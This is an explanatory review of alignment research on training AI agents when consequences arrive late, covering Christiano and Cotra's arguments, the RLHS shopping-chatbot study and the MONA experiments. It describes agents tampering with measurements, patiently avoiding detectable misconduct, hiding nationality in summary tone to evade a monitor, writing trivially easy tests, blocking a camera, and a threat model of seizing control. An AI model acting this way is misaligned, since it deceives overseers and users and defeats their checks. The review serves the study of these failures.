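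Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that pursues only short-term rewards. The developer asks the model to predict what it will predict at the next step, then uses the later prediction to score the earlier one. Only the last prediction is scored against the real result. To forecast whether a disk will fill in month twelve, the model could make a prediction every month, so that each reward arrives within a month. If the last prediction is accurate, the one before it must also be accurate to score well, and so on back to the first. A mistake repeated in every prediction, such as overlooking the backup program, may still not lower the model's reward until the real result arrives.

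### Christiano's shifting horizon

Patch C postpones a loss by accident, but in an online discussion in November 2022, Christiano described how delayed penalties could produce an agent that postpones trouble on purpose.

His example is a business that wants an AI system to write good code. The system has learned from quick feedback how code, servers and users behave, but it may be no better than a person at long-term planning. The business could give process-based feedback by reading the code, asking the system to explain its decisions and assessing the work without running it. It could also give outcomes-based feedback by running the code, monitoring the servers and seeing what users say in the first hour.

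Christiano expects businesses will often feel pressure to use outcomes in evaluation. For example, running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it, and it becomes more important as the engineer gets better and the reviewer becomes less able to evaluate the engineer's decisions. A business that only read the code might end up with worse software than its competitors.

But a score from the first hour rewards anything that makes that hour look good, including both good code and code that hides signs of trouble from the people measuring it. The business may be able to make its measurements secure enough to prevent such tampering. Christiano worries that people would still be in a lasting contest with many AI systems, each of which gains by getting around the measurements.

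Some of the tampering comes to light later, when the business talks to its users directly or notices that customers haven't come back. The business can then label these cases as examples of what not to do and add them to the training data. This quickly makes the tampering it found less common. However, two very different agents would avoid the penalty:

- An honest agent, which has learned not to tamper with the measurements.
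- A patient agent, which has learned not to tamper in any way that people would later catch.

Christiano adds that the same thing could happen without training on the bad cases. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and misbehave as soon as they can, a business that discards them will be left with the 5% that have long-term goals.

The penalty doesn't favor honest systems over patient ones. Suppose the example also includes honest systems, so that out of 100 systems, 90 tamper at the first opportunity, 5 are honest and 5 are patient. After the business discards the 90, the honest and patient shares have each risen from 5% to 50%. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the result depends on which kind training was more likely to produce in the first place.

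A larger penalty discourages a particular kind of tampering only if the business has some chance of discovering it. If tampering gains 3 points and the penalty for discovery is 100, tampering raises the expected score when the chance of discovery is below 3%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.3%.

Christiano compares the problem to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The developer wants an agent that does nothing bad, but trains it on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad. If the developer keeps training away every problem that people can still correct, the failures that remain will be the ones people can't correct. Christiano thought minor tampering was likely but not serious. He guessed, without much confidence, that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept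 using roughly the same methods.

Cotra makes a similar argument about Magma. If the company caught Alex in serious misconduct, it would probably penalise that action and search its records for others like it. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misconduct Magma can detect, and to shift Alex's best strategy towards avoiding anything people might punish later. A successful seizure of control would escape punishment, because nobody could lower the reward afterwards.

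In Cotra's scenario, honesty could at best earn as much reward as this strategy, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more. Some researchers have suggested that training would then favour honesty because it is simpler. Cotra did not find this convincing, but the argument has some merit. A patient agent, unlike an honest one, has to predict what investigators will find months later, and it loses reward whenever it predicts wrongly.

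### Objections to the argument

One participant in the discussion objected that Christiano's argument requires businesses to ignore the problem it describes. The participant argued that even a superhuman system would struggle to cover up tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage would come to light, and that companies already spend money to prevent similar problems, such as dishonest employees and shoddy accounting. Another participant replied that much of the harm would fall on society, and that companies would then train away each visible failure to end the immediate crisis, much as people overuse antibiotics.

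Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, and that AI systems wouldn't be very good at it until training made them so. But he thought that in many areas a little more training would let a business quickly get rid of any problem common enough to affect its profits. That extra training can favour patient agents. He thought there was a good chance that businesses would adopt a technical solution if a fairly easy one existed. Otherwise, he expected pressure to keep training away whatever problems people noticed, and he expected organisations willing to do so to have an advantage.

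A second objection was that the business might not need to train the system after release, because it would arrive able to do the job, like a consultant with thousands of years of programming experience. Christiano answered that such a system would presumably keep choosing actions that would have scored well in training, including any that fooled the measurements. If it behaved very differently after release, its work would probably get worse, and the business would have a reason to train it again. Some developers do keep training their systems after release. Cursor, for example, trains on its users' reactions.

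The same critic expected businesses to divide the work among separate AI systems. One might write code while another looked for bugs, each with its own simple measure of success. The systems would have to propose results that people could check, such as making a website faster by a certain amount, which would give them little opportunity for elaborate schemes.

Christiano also expected this division of labour and was fairly optimistic about it. But a testing system that earns credit for finding serious bugs can earn more by exaggerating them, and training it on exaggerations found later would bring back the original problem. He compared the people in charge to laypeople overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. Whether the laypeople would succeed depends on how much more the engineers know.

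Simple measures protect better against elaborate schemes than against ordinary shortcuts such as Patch A. The patch makes the order system faster, as promised, and a separate testing system would flag it only if the tests covered next year's orders.

Christiano said he would agree with someone who put the chance of avoiding a problem at 75% if developers kept building AI in the current way. He disagreed with 90% but found it plausible, and said it might depend on what counted as a problem. He thought 99% would be hard to defend.

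### Rewards from the real world

The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed using real-world results much more widely. They expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, with rewards based on measurements such as profits, exam results or health data. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The developer could also use the user's reports of how satisfied they were to correct the reward.

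Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this plan would fail. One reason is that a measurement can differ from what the user meant. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, an agent could raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The user would probably notice and complain, and Silver and Sutton's proposed correction might then work.

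The other reason is that the agent may misjudge plans it has never tried. An agent of this kind chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, because the reward comes only after it has acted. Training brings the estimates closer to the rewards in familiar situations, but an estimate for a new plan may be badly wrong. Normally the reward arrives and corrects it, but if the plan was to copy itself to a computer beyond the developer's control, the correction comes too late.

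Byrnes illustrates the gap between estimates and rewards with people who refuse an addictive drug. Their brains would reward them for taking it, but they have learned to expect bad consequences, so they never get the reward. Refusing is sensible for them, but a developer who had designed the reward and was relying on it to control their behaviour would consider it a failure.

When an agent misbehaves, developers currently switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well and will keep working for a while. It stops working once an agent is good enough at planning to treat the developer's interventions as obstacles and prepare for them. Until then, agents would keep improving and making money, so early success would be poor evidence that the method is safe.

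Byrnes's argument is mainly about agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. In 2025 he took the apparent niceness of language models as some evidence that they really were well behaved, because they get most of their habits from human writing. He also saw a small but growing amount of bad behaviour as reinforcement learning became more important. Coding agents such as Composer 2 learn from both human writing and reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say how far his argument applies to them.

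### From short training to long horizons

Even if developers train only on results from the first few weeks, agents will carry out work whose effects last for years. In early 2021, Christiano and Ngo debated what an agent would learn from the shorter period and apply to the longer one.

Christiano saw several ways an agent that can plan over 100 days might also plan over 10,000. It could apply a short-range forecast repeatedly. If it had learned to group hours into days and days into weeks, it might group weeks into months in the same way. It could also gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any later plan. He added that training over steadily longer periods would eliminate ways of thinking that don't work over longer periods. If training has already covered the range from a second to a month, a factor of about 2.6 million, the step from a month to two years looks small,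 since it is only a factor of 24.

Ngo thought that practice at a short task would do little to give an agent a goal for a much longer one, since reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over ten years. The agent would be more likely to carry over a general habit of following instructions, which it could learn from many different tasks and which has no strong bias towards whatever is easy to measure.

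Christiano replied that the same training could also teach the agent to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Ngo still thought following instructions was more natural to learn, because the agent sees the instructions and bases its actions on them, whereas it may not have a concept of reward for most of its training. Early on, it is also bad at fooling people. Ngo acknowledged that the argument is weaker where fooling people earns more reward. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them, which suggests they can learn about the evaluator quite early.

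They also disagreed about how much selection by late results could shape an agent. Ngo argued that developers make most of their progress through deliberate design and experiments lasting days or weeks, because year-long trials are slow. If an agent does well after a year without having trained on one-year results, there are only a few possible explanations, such as that its designers found a method that works or that the agent is deliberately deceiving them. The more the later check differs from the training, the fewer bad motives could lead an agent to do well on both.

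Ngo's point gives developers a reason to keep some late results out of training. If they train on every problem found after a year, the one-year check becomes another target the agent is trained to meet, and passing it is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in year three.

Christiano doubted that even a long evaluation could show whether an agent has good motives, because an agent that wants high ratings may behave as well as one that wants to help for as long as anyone watches. He would argue to pessimists that a serious effort had at least a 25% to 50% chance of producing an agent with good motives, and to optimists that the chance was at most 50% to 75%. He was more hopeful about progress in small steps, where an agent stays helpful as it becomes moderately more capable and then helps people train the next one.

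## Experiments that collect ratings before and after the consequences

Researchers can check an immediate judgement by asking for a rating, waiting for some of the consequences to appear, and then asking again. They have done this with shopping advice, research ideas and everyday chatbot conversations. If the later rating always differed from the early one by the same amount, a developer could correct the early one. But when the difference depends on who gave the advice, early ratings can rank a bad adviser above a good one.

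### Advice that a customer can't check

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop. In a typical case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three televisions. Its chatbot has a table of their prices and features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot for this information. After the conversation, the customer buys a television or leaves, and then rates the service.

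At that point the customer hasn't used the television, so the rating depends on what they expect of it. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing the conversation. The customer's state of mind when the conversation ends at step k is z, and the state of the world, including which televisions really have 8K, is s. The customer's utility is the sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t) from step k to step k + N, where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what a customer in state of mind z goes on to do.

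- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s comes from the customer's own belief, b(s | z).
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z) when s comes from a simulator's belief, P(s | w), where w is the information the simulator has.

The customer's state of mind z appears in both the foresight value and the hindsight value because the conversation affects what the customer buys, but in the hindsight value it doesn't affect how good the purchase looks. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A persuasive chatbot leaves the customer 95% sure that it does, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chance of 8K in the simulator is 10%, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

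The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the simulator and the judge. For each kind of advice, they collected 10,000 training comparisons like this:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops that sell the same three products.
2. After each conversation, it chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
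3. In hindsight training, the simulator reveals something about the result, such as whether the television has 8K. Ordinary training on immediate feedback skips this step.
4. The judge picks the shop with the more satisfying service.
5. Training makes answers like those of the preferred chatbot more likely.

They repeated this with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. For example, a diner might need a gluten-free menu. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features, and the chatbot's table sometimes left a feature unspecified.

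Liang and colleagues used a utility score to measure how well the customer really did. The score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the more expensive one gives 0.77.

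The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the simulated shop, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. In one conversation, the table didn't list the resolution of the cheapest television, and a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer it was 8K. With restaurant and course advice, satisfaction also rose during training as true utility fell.

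### Two hundred human shoppers

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than people, so the researchers also recruited 200 people online. Each of ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants, with half randomly assigned to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate measures how often buyers wanted to return it.

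| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would think the two chatbots were about equally good, with the worse one very slightly ahead. Applying the same correction to both ratings would not help, because one chatbot's rating fell by 1.09 points and the other's barely changed. Among people who used the hindsight chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get better results. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between immediate ratings and results for the other chatbot.

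The difference in hindsight ratings among these participants is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). But the 100 people in each group shared ten scenarios and saw answers that the chatbots had generated in advance, so the result is weaker evidence about other products than the p-value suggests. The hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the ten scenarios, which partly eases this concern.

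A more serious limitation is that participants typically finished in about five minutes, and the fact they learned at the end had been in the chatbot's table all along. A judge with access to the table could have caught the false claims without hindsight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges should check what an adviser tells them, but weaker evidence about consequences that nobody can look up, such as how many orders a company will receive in June.

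A judge with hindsight can still miss a loss that nobody reveals. In another simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight chatbot recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although the table listed another for $770. The customer's utility was 0.81 instead of 1, but someone who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain.

### How much the simulator's mistakes matter

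Developers usually can't wait for real outcomes during training, so the method depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator need not give the chatbot a reason to deceive anyone. The developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so nothing the chatbot says can change the forecast. Their results give this some support, since true utility dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the simulator. However, the simulation task was easy because it mostly involved checking whether a product met a stated requirement.

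Using an independent simulator removes the reward for persuading it, but a chatbot can still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K, a chatbot that steers customers towards those televisions earns high rewards even if everything it tells them is true. Random mistakes would mostly average out over 10,000 comparisons, but a consistent one trains the chatbot to give bad advice.

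The judge also has access to the conversation when it rates the result, so a chatbot may still get a higher rating by being charming or by preparing the customer for disappointment.

Code makes independence much harder to achieve. To forecast what a patch will do, the simulator has to read or run code that the agent wrote. In the notation above, the forecast changes from P(s | w) to P(s | w, a), where a is the agent's action. A comment in the patch might wrongly state that another program deletes the old files. The agent might also spread the code that creates the files across several modules, so that the simulator is less likely to detect how fast they accumulate.

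This doesn't necessarily ruin the training. Suppose the simulator predicts with probability d that patch A will fill the disk. It scores the patch −10 if it predicts this and 10 otherwise, so the average score is 10 − 20d. Patch B scores 7, so patch A scores higher on average only if d is below 15%. An agent that lowers d from 90% to 50% raises patch A's average score from −8 to 0, but still scores higher with patch B. The training is in danger when the agent can write code whose effects the simulator hardly ever predicts.

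A developer can reduce the agent's influence on the forecast by deleting comments before the simulator reads the patch. Better still, a separate program could run the patch on a day's orders, count the leftover files and pass only that count to the simulator. The agent could then change the forecast only by changing what the patch does in the test, but this method requires someone to think of counting files beforehand.

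The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that comparing two policies over N steps of hindsight gives an error of at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards in one step. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, six months of hindsight leaves a possible error of 4.8 times R, and two years leaves 0.7 times R. The bound shrinks because distant rewards count for less, so it stays large for someone who cares about next year's losses almost as much as this month's. Six simulated months would miss patch C's full disk, as six real months do.

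### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal is closer to an agent's plan, because nobody can look up whether it will work. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from an AI system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out some of the ideas.

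Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a human or an AI system had produced it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Of the 66 people who signed up, 43 finished, spending 103 hours on average. They completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

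| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness ratings fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. If each idea counts as one data point, AI ideas dropped significantly more than human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' lead before the work was also significant on all four, but the human ideas' lead afterwards was not significant on any. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

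Si and colleagues also ran a test that treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, and human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same paper largely reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, so the test with 43 data points is safer.

Selection of high-scoring ideas probably explains little of the drop, since the participants received their ideas at random.

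Part of the explanation is that the early reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Later reviewers could see whether the method had worked, and also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements. The AI system had also often proposed ambitious studies. For one idea, it suggested recruiting native speakers of different languages to rate a model's answers, which early reviewers found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six hardly changes the result, and AI ideas still lose 1.92 points on effectiveness.

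The two rounds of scores are not strictly comparable, because most of the people who scored the papers had not scored the proposals, and effectiveness meant a predicted result in the first round and a measured one in the second. A stricter second group could explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but it couldn't easily explain why the AI ideas lost so much more, since the later reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI.

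### Predicting which idea will work

The average effectiveness score for human ideas was almost the same in the early ratings (4.83) as in the late ones (4.78). But the correlation between the early and late scores of individual ideas was only 0.02 for human ideas, and 0.17 for AI ideas. An accurate average doesn't help a developer who wants to reward the better of two proposals, because that requires informative ratings of each proposal.

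These correlations are uncertain because each is based on only 19 or 24 ideas. The true correlation for AI ideas could be as high as about 0.5. Disagreement between reviewers also pushes the correlations towards zero. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, note that experts in the earlier study agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two large AI conferences.

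Language-model judges may have similar difficulty. Li and Chen started with early versions of 26 research ideas and paired two later versions of each. One was the version that the original researchers carried out, with its results removed, and the other was a quick, untested rewrite by a language model. A judge that saw only the text preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its choice changed when the order was changed. On expected effectiveness, it preferred the rewrite by 13 to 10. These results suggest that the text gives a judge little sign of which ideas have been tested in an experiment, though the choices aren't necessarily mistakes, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it better.

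Newer models may propose much better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI systems carried out the proposals themselves. The best of 50 ideas from the open model Qwen3-235B beat the existing solution on both tasks. This shows that some of the ideas work, but it doesn't show that a judge could have picked them out beforehand.

The same experiments show a problem with scoring ideas by their results. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of them to run. If GPT-5's failures had lowered the ideas' scores, Claude would have lost reward because of them. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning ideas at random and checking the quality of the code, which reviewers rated the same for both groups.

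### Chatbot conversations two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to collect ratings before and after the consequences in people's everyday lives. They built BITE, a browser extension that detects when someone asks a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, and prompts them to rate the answer. It then checks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. When one appears, BITE shows the user the original conversation and prompts them to rate it again.

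Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations.

| Rating | Number raised | Number lowered | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
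| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.083 |

Trust mostly fell, and some of the reasons fit the theory well. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another participant raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

With so few people, though, the results are weak evidence. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. The result for clarity may also rest on very little data. All 29 changes were downward, which would give a p-value far below one in a million if they were independent. The usual approximation for this test gives 0.068 when only four values change and all four fall, so the researchers may have averaged each participant's ratings,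 with just four people lowering their average for clarity.

An email is also weak evidence that anything has happened. A message from a hotel might confirm a booking or be an advertisement, and BITE can't establish whether the chatbot's advice caused the booking. More than half of the conversations never received a second rating, and those may have turned out differently from the rest.

The questions may also have changed people's minds. One participant said that repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. To measure this, the researchers could have asked for some second ratings after 44 hours without waiting for an email. If trust fell just as much in those cases, the consequences would not explain the drop. BITE does show that people will give second ratings during normal work, so a larger study is feasible.

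### When the later rating is worse

A person who rates a decision after seeing its consequences has more information but may use it badly. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the result reveals nothing new about whether the decision was sensible.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3, giving it 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students had been told the risk, so the man's death was no evidence that the physician had misjudged it.

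In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave noticeably higher ratings after a success.

Hindsight bias is a related error in which people believe afterwards that the result was more predictable than it was. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain some of the changes they saw. The two errors can add up. After a disk fills, an engineer may overestimate how obvious the risk was and also blame the agent for bad luck.

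Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes good evidence about a decision. If the decision-maker knew more than the judge, a bad result may reveal that they ignored something. In the shopping study, the chatbot had the product table, so a television without 8K was strong evidence of bad advice. A judge can also learn from outcomes how risky similar decisions are. In the research study, an experiment's result was some evidence about the idea, but a single attempt also depends on luck and the researcher's skill.

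A judge who already knows that patch A's risk is 20% learns nothing about the decision from seeing whether one company's disk filled, but an engineer with outcome bias would still rate the patch by that result.

Averaging many such ratings can favour the wrong patch, just as comparisons can. Suppose engineers give patch A a 5 out of 5 when the disk survives and a 1 when it fills, and always give patch B a 4. Patch A then averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, which is higher than patch B's 4, because a five-point scale cannot represent a loss ten times as large as the gain.

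An experiment can also measure outcome bias directly. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Teovanović and colleagues had people rate ten decisions, then rate them again a week later with different outcomes. The decisions hadn't changed, so people who ignored outcomes should have given roughly the same ratings both times. Researchers could do something similar with code by showing reviewers the same patch, then telling some that a disk later filled up and others that a year passed without problems.

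The delays in all three studies were short compared with the life of most software. Shoppers waited a few minutes and BITE's users about two days. The research projects had up to three months, after which reviewers judged a four-page paper and its code, not whether anyone later found the idea useful. An engineer who rated the three patches again after any of those delays would still find that the order system ran fastest with patch A or C and that the disk had plenty of free space.

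## Experiments that train agents on forward-looking approval

A developer who can't wait for late consequences has to train on a forecast of them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this without rewarding tricks that benefit the agent several steps later. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns only its own reward, but the overseer who sets that reward looks ahead.

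### Scoring each step on its own

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. In state s_t, it favours the action a_t that maximises

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …],

where r is the reward for one step, E is the average over possible futures, and γ can again make later rewards count for less. MONA favours the action that maximises

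r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t).

Here r_I is the step's immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. This sum includes no rewards from later steps.

Suppose an agent works on an order system in two steps. It first sets how full the disk must be to trigger an alarm, and then installs patch A or patch B. A trial replays a month of old orders. The patch scores its gain in speed, 10 for A or 7 for B, minus 5 if the alarm sounds. Patch A leaves behind files that trigger an alarm set at 40% full but not one set at 95%. The overseer gives the 40% alarm 3 points and the 95% alarm 1, because a late warning seems less useful.

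| First step | Second step | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Patch A | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Early alarm | Patch B | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Late alarm | Patch A | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Late alarm | Patch B | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Ordinary training favours the late alarm with patch A, which has the highest total score. MONA favours the early alarm in the first step, because it scores 3 and the late alarm scores 1, and then patch B, which scores 7 against 5 for patch A. The late alarm would raise the best score available in the second step from 7 to 10, but MONA gives the first step no credit for that increase. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, meaning that it requires at least two steps and no single step is enough.

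MONA doesn't help with patch C. The patch's compressed files keep the disk below 40%, so the patch scores 10 in the second step whichever alarm the agent has set. This is single-step reward hacking, and preventing it still depends on the overseer foreseeing that the disk will be full in month twelve.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general result about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and thereby affect a reward in its objective. Later rewards aren't in the MONA objective, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare for them. This weakens the pressure towards Christiano's patient agent, which avoids only the misconduct that people would later catch. But the proof doesn't cover goals an agent picked up elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

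### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which a multi-step trick earns a high reward. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent earned a reward based on the share of tests its code passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged.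 Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher in training than the MONA agent but did worse on tests the researchers had kept back.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests too, since they were just as correct. Lindner thought the rater probably preferred more thorough tests, even though its instructions were to check correctness. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore suggests that a slight preference for good preparation can be enough, but it doesn't show what happens when the overseer can't tell good preparation from bad.

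The second environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasons. The agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

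The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and rarely set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced its performance. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so it learned to signal it through tone first. A developer can't assume that removing a penalty will make an agent state its reasons openly.

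The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, although the designers want only one box in the hole. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. The approval came from the forecasts of a simulated expert that always pushes in one box.

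*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

MONA can also remove a trick that the agent has already learned. To check whether MONA had succeeded only because its agent never found the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. After MONA training, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in one box.

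An episode on the grid can last 50 steps, so the researchers could also count rewards from the next few steps. When this horizon was long enough, the agent blocked the camera again. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent behaved well at longer horizons because the trick took longer to produce a reward. A developer who doesn't know how long a trick would take has to guess a safe horizon.

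The researchers also added random errors to the expert's approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a range of horizons still worked without reward hacking. Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered. He expected consistent mistakes to be more dangerous than random ones, because an overseer could repeatedly reward the same bad preparation.

### Approval that depends on results

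An agent can relearn the tricks if the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, because the copy responded to their tone.

In the order system, for example, if the overseer could perfectly forecast the second step's score and added it to the approval, the late alarm would earn 1 + 10 = 11 and the early alarm 3 + 7 = 10. An agent trained with MONA would then learn to choose the late alarm, as it would under ordinary training. A more accurate forecast of the measured reward can therefore make the agent's behaviour worse when that reward omits something important.

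Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to approve a step because the plan makes sense, without checking its real results. The overseer may ask the agent for an explanation or spend weeks researching the question. The safest option is to approve only steps that the overseer could build on to finish the task, but this restricts the agent most. Recognising a useful step is usually easier than completing the whole plan, so they expect that asking how useful a step looks will often work better.

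They also criticise simulated hindsight, the method that improved the shopping chatbots, because an overseer who sees an outcome could reward a multi-step trick that produced it. They would rather use foresight and deal with single-step tricks separately. The shopping chatbot's false claims were mostly a single-step problem, so the two sets of experiments don't settle which method is better. A harder test would use an agent that can both mislead its judge and prepare later tricks.

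Filan pointed out that the approach could also fail if the overseer can tell that late alarms lead to high scores but not why. An overseer who sees no benefit in the late alarm won't reward it, and neither will one who understands that it hides the leftover files. Lindner thought this failure was unlikely when a person thinks through a plan, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. Traders who spotted the trick would bet on a high score, and the overseer would see the encouraging price but not the reason for it.

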